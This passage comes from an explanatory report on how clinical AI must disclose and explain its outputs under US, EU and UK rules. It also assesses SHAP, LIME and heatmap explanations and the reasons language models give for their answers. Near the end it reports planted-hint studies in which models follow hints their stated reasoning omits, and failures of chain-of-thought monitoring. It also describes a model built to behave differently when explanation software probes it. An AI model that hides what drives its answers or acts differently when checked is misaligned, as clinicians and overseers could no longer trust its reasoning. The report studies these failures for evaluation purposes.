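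ONC made concessions on other points but did not change its position on model cards. It had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14. It kept the basic privacy and security criteria, which the hospital association had also defended. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record systems, welcomed several of the changes in its first statement but did not mention model cards.

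ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the cards, but its own rules made that likely. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a developer could put the information behind a link instead of displaying it. ONC (2024) also allowed hospitals to restrict access to selected users. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence of how useful the cards were to a committee. The invented patient's doctor could not have learned from any of the 31 attributes that the creatinine was old, but they would have helped the committee find out whether the model had been tested on similar patients and who was supposed to be monitoring it.

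The nondiscrimination rule is a weak substitute for a disclosure requirement. It requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. To do that, a hospital has to know what the inputs are. HTI-1 required developers to disclose the use of demographic data. HTI-5 removes that requirement but leaves the hospital's duty in place, so the hospital will have to get the information by contract.

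A decision-support tool stays outside FDA's device review only if it lets a professional review the basis of its recommendations, and FDA's recommended disclosures on purpose, inputs and validation cover much of the same information as the 31 attributes. Developers of such tools still have a reason to write this information down, even though nobody checks it in advance. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it calls the nondiscrimination rule the only federal minimum requirement left for these tools.

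### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs.

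Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. This comes closer to reviewability than anything in American law, but Article 14 doesn't list what a screen has to show. A hospital could argue that nobody can interpret a readmission score correctly without the dates of its inputs, and a developer could reply that training and an override button are enough. No decisions have settled this, because the duty is not yet in force for these systems.

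Article 86 lets the person affected by a decision, in this case the patient, ask for an explanation when an organisation based that decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

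A clinical module can count as high-risk in two ways. The more common is that it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Under the Medical Device Regulation, this includes most software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions. A readmission score that helps doctors decide on treatment would probably qualify, but one that the hospital uses only to plan beds would not.

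A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services. Article 86 applies only to uses on this list, so it gives a patient no right to an explanation of an ordinary readmission score, even if the score is part of a high-risk device.

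Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties but depends on that chapter to define which systems it covers. A hospital that uses AI for emergency triage would be wise to prepare the explanations Article 86 requires now. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide instructions and clinical evidence.

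The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. A new provision, Article 2(13), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows it to limit certain duties, including Articles 13 and 14, where product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, but a hospital writing a specification today can't be sure which parts of Article 14 will apply to a readmission score.

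In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the Act. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in that section. If legislators accept the proposal, Articles 13 and 14 would affect clinical software only to the extent that medical device law adopts their content.

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to generated text even when the system isn't high-risk. It requires providers of generative AI to mark output as artificial in a machine-readable form, with an exception for tools that don't substantially alter the meaning of their input. A developer might claim that exception for a summariser. The mark shows only that software wrote the text, so it doesn't help a clinician tell a correct summary from a wrong one.

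### The Court of Justice on automated scores

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

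For the readmission score, such an explanation could be "with a typical creatinine, your risk would have been 26% instead of 32%". Because the explanation must describe what the company really did, it must in effect be faithful.

The ruling has limited value for clinical oversight. It gives the right to an explanation to the patient, who must ask for it and will usually get it after the decision. The explanation concerns how the result was produced, so a correct one may not mention that the creatinine value was old. The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

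The rule probably doesn't cover a decision by a doctor who weighs the score against an examination and a conversation with the patient. But human involvement doesn't always put a score outside the rule. In C-634/21, a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. The rule might therefore apply if a hospital offers home visits only to patients who score above 30% and its staff never depart from the list.

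### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Whether a module counts as a device depends mainly on the purpose the developer states for it. Many software devices are in class I, the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. The manufacturer must supply the information people need to use the device safely, but this is again information about the product in general. The MHRA set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, so these requirements may change.

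NHS England adds two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to developers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Both require a clinical safety officer, a safety case and a hazard log, which is a list of the ways the system could harm patients and the measures that reduce each risk. Both can apply to software that is not a medical device, including a summariser that the MHRA does not regulate.

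A hazard log resembles the table of errors and checks that a hospital would draw up for its own specification. Suppose the log lists "summary omits an allergy" as a hazard and "clinician reviews the summary" as the measure against it. The developer then has to verify that the review works, which is hard if the clinician sees nothing that would reveal the omission. The standards don't prescribe a source link or an allergy list on the screen, but they give a hospital good grounds for asking how the review is supposed to work.

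In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. NHS England expects summarising scribes to have at least class I medical device status. Their suppliers must also comply with DCB0129 and the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national checklist that covers safety, data protection and security. The organisation that deploys the scribe must comply with DCB0160 and assess the risks to patients' privacy. Since January 2026, suppliers have been able to join a national registry by self-certifying that they meet the requirements.

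Under the guidance, the clinician should also review and correct the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The guidance was not written for record summarisers, whose readers often can't correct the text from memory.

### Duties about the model and duties about the output

The table sorts the duties into "model", for information that is the same for every patient, and "output", for information about the individual result.

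| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Model or output | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Cures Act guidance: purpose, inputs, development and validation | Recommended | Model | Clinician |
| US, Cures Act guidance: patient-specific information and missing data | Recommended | Output | Clinician |
| US, HTI-1: 31 source attributes | In force until 28 December 2026 | Model | Hospital committee, clinician |
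| EU, AI Act Article 13: instructions for use | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (devices) | Model | Hospital |
| EU, AI Act Article 14: effective oversight | Same dates | Output, but with no list of what to display | Clinician |
| EU, AI Act Article 86: explanation of a decision | Start date open to argument | Output | Patient |
| EU, GDPR and case C-203/22: explanation of an automated result | In force | Output | Patient |
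| UK, device regulations: information for safe use | In force | Model | Clinician |
| England, DCB0129 and DCB0160: hazard log and safety case | In force | Model, unless a safety measure adds something to each output | Safety staff |
| England, scribe guidance: review before use | In force as guidance | Output, but the task falls on the clinician | Patient |

Only two rows cover what a developer should do to help a clinician with an individual output. One is a recommendation, so developers can take a different approach, and the other won't apply to devices before August 2028. A hospital that wants the date of each laboratory value or a link from each sentence to its source should assume it has to ask for them.

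Summaries are more likely than risk scores to fall outside these duties. The Cures Act test concerns the basis of a recommendation, and a summary line such as "apixaban stopped" doesn't recommend anything. FDA includes "patient data reports and summaries" among its types of decision support, but both of its examples propose something. One suggests assessments before discharge, and the other gathers possible care instructions for the discharge papers. FDA does not count software that solely displays or prints medical information as decision support. A generated summary also selects and rewrites information from the record, but a developer can argue that it still makes no recommendation.

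HTI-1's scope was similarly open to argument. It covered models that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions. A readmission score clearly fits that description, but a plain summary of old notes may not. In the EU, a summariser whose stated purpose is administrative may not be a medical device or fall under a use listed in Annex III, in which case Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't apply. The gap is smallest in England, because the safety standards there cover health IT that isn't a device.

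Whether software counts as a device also depends on who reads its output. FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and some hospitals use AI to write discharge summaries for patients. If a clinician edits and signs the text first, the developer can argue that the user is the clinician rather than the patient, which makes the quality of the clinician's review even more important.

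A small change in wording can also change what the law requires of a summary. Under American law, the line "apixaban stopped" may need no supporting information. Adding "consider restarting apixaban" would be a recommendation, and the developer would then have to let the doctor review its basis or have the module regulated as a device. In both cases, the doctor needs to see the note recording that apixaban was restarted.

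## Judging feature attributions and heatmaps as grounds for review

A doctor who wants to know why a model predicted a 32% readmission risk will usually get a feature attribution, which divides the prediction among its inputs. FDA's guidance gives developers a reason to supply one. For an image, the equivalent is a heatmap, which colours the regions that affected the output most. The calculations for both are well defined, but in trials these explanations have rarely helped clinicians notice that a prediction was wrong.

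Readmission scores don't use images, but most studies of clinicians working with AI do. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and 29 of them used images or video. Evidence about heatmaps therefore often has to substitute for evidence about charts of blood results.

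### How SHAP divides a prediction

*Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review that covers prediction models in cancer care, names SHAP and LIME as the most widely used methods for explaining a model after training. SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when the software adds that input, taken over every possible order of adding them:

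φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain input i. The term v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change from adding input i. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

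A model with two inputs that reinforce each other, smaller than the three-input model in the earlier worked example, shows why the averaging is necessary. It gives the invented patient a risk of 18% with neither input, 24% with earlier admissions only, 22% with raised creatinine only and 32% with both.

| Order of adding the inputs | Change from earlier admissions | Change from creatinine |
|---|---|---|
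| Admissions, then creatinine | 18% to 24%: 6 points | 24% to 32%: 8 points |
| Creatinine, then admissions | 22% to 32%: 10 points | 18% to 22%: 4 points |
| Average (the SHAP share) | 8 points | 6 points |

The two shares add up to 14 points, the gap between 18% and 32%. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations to evaluate and 30 give more than a billion, so the software usually evaluates only a sample of them or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

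The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the creatinine result is six weeks old. If a doctor repeated the test and got a typical result, the risk would fall to 24%. The drop would be 8 points rather than creatinine's SHAP share of 6, because a SHAP share averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which features can be added, and does not predict what happens when one value changes.

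A missing input is even harder to notice. The shares always add up to the whole gap, so the chart never has an unexplained remainder that might make a doctor wonder what the model left out. If the patient has nobody at home and the model has no input for that, the chart looks just as complete.

### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The software makes many altered copies of the patient's inputs and runs the original model on each. It then gives more weight to the copies that resemble the patient and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum. The fitting looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

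Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

In this formula, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the original model's prediction for it, and w(z) is its weight. The published method also penalises complexity to keep the explanation short. The weights in g are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for cases similar to this patient.

The two-input model has four possible copies, with predictions of 18%, 24%, 22% and 32%. If each altered input halves a copy's weight, LIME gives 8.7 points to earlier admissions and 6.7 to creatinine. If each altered input cuts the weight to a tenth, LIME gives them 9.6 and 7.6. SHAP gave 8 and 6 for the same patient and model. All these results are calculated correctly, but they differ because the person who set up the software chose what to average and how strongly to favour close copies.

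### How an image heatmap works

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, appearing in 20 of the studies.

An image model passes an X-ray through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid that records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would change with a small change in each grid, and uses the average over the grid as its weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it:

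heat = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ)

Aₖ is the grid from filter k, and wₖ is its weight. In a common type of network, the final grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a sizeable area of the chest. The heatmap marks a location but doesn't identify a finding there. If it covers the lower left lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch of infection, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner.

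### Technical weaknesses

The SHAP and LIME figures above differ only slightly and rank the inputs the same way, but with real models the rankings can differ too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most, and sometimes on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve these conflicts and tended to go with a favourite method. Rahman and colleagues' participants tolerated such conflicts when the prediction was correct, but someone checking whether it is correct can't rely on a list of reasons that changes with the attribution method.

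**The comparison patient.** To measure an input's effect, SHAP replaces it with values from other patients, because the model can't run with an input missing. The 18% starting point belongs to a patient with no earlier admissions and a typical creatinine. If the developer starts instead from a typical heart failure patient, who has also had earlier admissions, the starting risk is 24%. Earlier admissions then get no points, because both patients have them, and creatinine gets 8. The chart for the same 32% risk changes from "admissions +8, creatinine +6" to "creatinine +8". Both charts correctly show how this patient differs from a comparison patient, but a clinician can't interpret either without knowing who the comparison patient is.

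**Related inputs.** Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, from the creatinine result. Suppose a developer adds eGFR to the model, and either abnormal value alone raises the risk as much as both together. The Shapley formula then gives 8.7 points to earlier admissions and 2.7 each to creatinine and eGFR. Kidney function now appears as two minor factors, although both values come from the same old blood sample.

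Changing one of two related inputs can also produce an impossible patient. If the software replaces the creatinine but keeps the eGFR, the model may score someone whose kidneys are both healthy and failing. Its training data contained no such patients, so its scores for them may be meaningless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on real cases but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the explanation software's artificial ones. The explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. A hospital's supplier is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that an attribution can depend heavily on artificial cases that no clinician will ever see.

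**Heatmaps that don't depend on the model.** *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple test of whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. The test replaces a trained image model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the model has learned. A faithful heatmap should change completely. Heatmaps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed, because these methods largely trace the edges in the picture whatever the model has learned. Plain Grad-CAM passed. Only two of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review used guided backpropagation, so this failure affects few of the clinical results. Still, a heatmap that neatly outlines the anatomy is not evidence that the model used it, and a buyer can ask whether the supplier has run this test.

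**Influence and cause.** According to *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but does not necessarily cause the outcome. Mukundan and colleagues' paper on validity gives a standard formula for how an association absorbs the effect of a factor the model omits. An input's apparent effect equals its own effect plus the omitted factor's effect multiplied by how strongly the input and the omitted factor are associated.

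In an invented example, a raised creatinine by itself adds 2 points to the risk of readmission, and severe heart disease, which the model does not record, adds 10. Severe disease is 40 percentage points more common among patients with a raised creatinine. A linear model will then give creatinine 2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6 points, 4 of which come from the heart disease. This does no harm when the model is used to predict readmission, because creatinine is a useful marker of the disease. It becomes harmful if a doctor reads "creatinine +6" as advice to lower creatinine. Stopping a diuretic might do that, but it could also let fluid build up and send the patient back to hospital.

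### The Jabbour trial

Most of these weaknesses concern explanations that misdescribe the model or are easy to misread. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested explanations that plainly showed what was wrong with the model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states completed at least one case in its online survey.

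The cases described patients with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants made three assessments per case, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each responsible. They first saw two cases without AI, then six with it and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

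The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the AI's predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. In both groups, three of the six AI cases came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs, as University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

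| What participants saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

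If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's age, a heatmap that highlights the collarbone is a faithful explanation, and in principle any clinician can see from it that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them. Participants also had the history, the examination and the blood results.

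The participants may have had no reason to be suspicious. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics. Training might improve on this result, though the trial did not test that. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and people who read X-rays for a living might learn more from a heatmap. Participants could have been less careful in a web survey than on a ward, because nobody's health depended on their answers. But they also had no other patients waiting, and according to an editorial published with the study, time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

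### Trials with other clinicians and other explanations

The clearest recent benefit is in skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. Average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the system also gave its reasons in words and marked the relevant region. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

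Two features of the trial limit what it can show about attributions. Everyone saw the images with plain AI first and then the same images with explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors remember few medical images, though the evidence they cite comes from radiology. The explanations were also unlike SHAP or a standard heatmap. The researchers had trained the system on dermatologists' annotations to recognise the visual signs that distinguish a melanoma from a mole. A dermatologist can look at the mole and check whether a named sign is there, which makes the explanation much more like a source link than an attribution such as "creatinine +6".

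*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that works out how far a cancer has spread, found a similar advantage in explanations that users can compare with the scan. When an explanation let users verify individual lesions, they could find the model's errors about those lesions, but it did not help them judge how the model had combined the lesions into a stage.

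In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, and standard heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best combination, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each method was tested on only two cases, so the difficulty of particular images could explain some of the differences between methods.

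The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. These findings add to the concern that explanations may mislead junior staff.

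Across the larger studies, explanations had mixed effects on performance. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured performance, and explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create trust that the advice does not deserve. In two other studies, clinicians trusted the AI less once they saw its explanation of a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues used a broad definition of explanation, so these counts do not show the effect of SHAP or Grad-CAM alone.

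In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 68% of the studies that measured decisions directly reported a positive effect, but some of those gains came from the AI's prediction rather than from its explanation. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The last increase was not statistically significant. In the only study that ran live in a hospital, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

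Only six of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made its prediction wrong. But 73% of the studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that clinicians understand and trust its explanations without any evidence that the explanations help them catch more errors. Many of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

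The results may be poor partly because clinicians judge an explanation by whether it matches what they expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a clinician approved of a SHAP chart because the top feature, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Geneticists in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found AI support most useful when it agreed with their own reasoning. Overall, the support had little effect on their diagnoses.

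This check can catch a model that relies on something absurd, although it mostly failed to do so in the Jabbour trial. It doesn't work when an error looks reasonable. For example, a heart specialist expects a raised creatinine to contribute to a high readmission risk, so seeing it highlighted wouldn't reveal that the score was wrong.

### Interpretable models, validation and the uses of attribution

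*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) examines the wider debate about whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, including arguments from patients' autonomy and informed consent. When the aim is to catch errors, the dispute is mainly about what should replace attributions or whether they have a narrower use.

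In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing black box models with interpretable ones. Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because then the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also holds that simpler models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful.

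For risk scores, the evidence on accuracy largely supports Rudin. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that machine learning performed no better on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. A readmission score can therefore often be a formula or a points table. Clinicians can inspect every step of such a calculation, so the problem of explanation methods disagreeing does not arise. This does not help with summaries, because no interpretable model can yet write one.

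The idea that people catch more errors with a transparent model has less support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate New York flat prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's inner workings could predict its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Clinicians know more about their patients than these participants knew about flats, so the result may not carry over. But an open formula has the same limitation as a SHAP chart, in that it includes the creatinine value but not its date.

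In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reliably explain an individual prediction, and that clinicians rely on their own assumptions to interpret a highlighted region. They recommend rigorous validation in varied populations instead. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that evidence of its effects should justify using AI, as it does for drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium.

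The Jabbour trial fits this position. Clinicians who looked at heatmaps mostly missed the age bias, but a developer who compared the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses in patients over 80 would have found it quickly. However, the comparison has to use the right data. *Mask of Truth* describes how medical image models can rely on irrelevant parts of an image, which makes them look more accurate than they are until someone tests them on data from elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues add that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets can leave the same misleading pattern in both.

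Validation also measures performance across groups of patients. A well-validated readmission score can still receive a six-week-old creatinine, and a doctor can't detect that from the score's average accuracy over 10,000 patients. Similarly, a doctor can't learn from a drug trial that the pharmacy has sent the wrong tablets. Medicine handles that problem by printing the name and dose on the box, so the doctor can check the individual case without understanding how the drug works.

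Defenders of attribution make a more modest claim, that it helps developers find faults. Early evidence came from the LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. In medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) that heatmaps drew their attention to the metal markers technicians place on X-rays. These markers helped the model identify the hospital, which was a useful shortcut because pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals.

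The students did much better with explanations than the clinicians in the Jabbour trial. The students had been trained in how models fail, and their only task was to judge the model. Developers and hospital safety staff are in a similar position, and they can look at hundreds of charts together. If creatinine dominates the attributions for nearly every patient, or the hospital's own code number appears among the top features, that is worth investigating. But attribution is a weak way to find faults that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the methods they tested worked poorly when the user did not already know which shortcut to look for. A review committee can therefore use attribution to supplement validation but not to replace it.

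The other claim for attribution is that it prompts clinicians to ask questions. Most of the intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed expected to use it this way. The trials offer some support, but mainly for explanations designed to create doubt. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies that found a safety benefit both used such explanations. One of them set contrasting explanations against each other. An ordinary attribution chart, by contrast, shows only the factors behind the model's answer.

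A hospital that wants the prompt could ask for each bar in the chart to show the measurement's date and normal range. Some participants in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted to see this information.

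## Judging the reasons a language model gives for its own output

A language model can explain an output in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a chart of contributions. If a doctor asks why the invented patient's readmission risk is 32%, the model might answer "poor adherence", meaning that the patient doesn't take medicines as prescribed. The doctor can treat this as a report of what produced the number or as a claim about the patient. Most research has tested whether stated reasons accurately report what produced the output, and has found that they often don't.

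### Reasoning before an answer and a justification after it

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with hard problems because the model computes each step from text that includes the earlier ones. A justification that a user requests afterwards, like the summariser's reply about apixaban, can't have contributed to the answer. The model produces it from text that already includes the answer, so the reasons tend to fit that answer whether or not it is right. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself does not ensure a faithful explanation.

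Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but the model can also still use the original prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information from the prompt can reach the answer, one through the written steps and one that bypasses them. A model might write four sensible steps about a patient's fluid balance and then give a diagnosis that depends mainly on a remark in the referral letter, which none of the steps mention.

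### Tests with planted hints

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the stated reasons mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that a suggested answer could sway a model even when the model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Those models are long out of date, but later ones have the same problem to varying degrees. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in general knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

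*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average rate was only 53.9%. These rates are approximate because what counts as acknowledging the hint is partly a matter of judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

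A buyer should also ask which text the clinician will see. In a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Products often show only the final answer. Showing the full reasoning would reveal more, but it would give the clinician several more paragraphs to read.

Tests on medical questions give similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 92% to about 27%. The explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 51% of cases, but acknowledging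 the hints did not stop it from following wrong ones.

A line that states the correct answer is close to an instruction, and a doctor who typed it would already know it was there. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often something in a real record would mislead a model. It provides better evidence about the explanations, which gave medical reasons for an answer that the model had chosen because of the hint. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), an earlier medical benchmark, scored models on their accuracy and on whether they acknowledged and resisted misleading cues. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model it tested did well on both safety and performance.

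### Tests that change a fact about the patient

A more realistic test changes something a record would normally contain. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models patient descriptions with up to 22 attributes and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one attribute at a time and sampled at least a thousand responses with and without it for the cases they scored.

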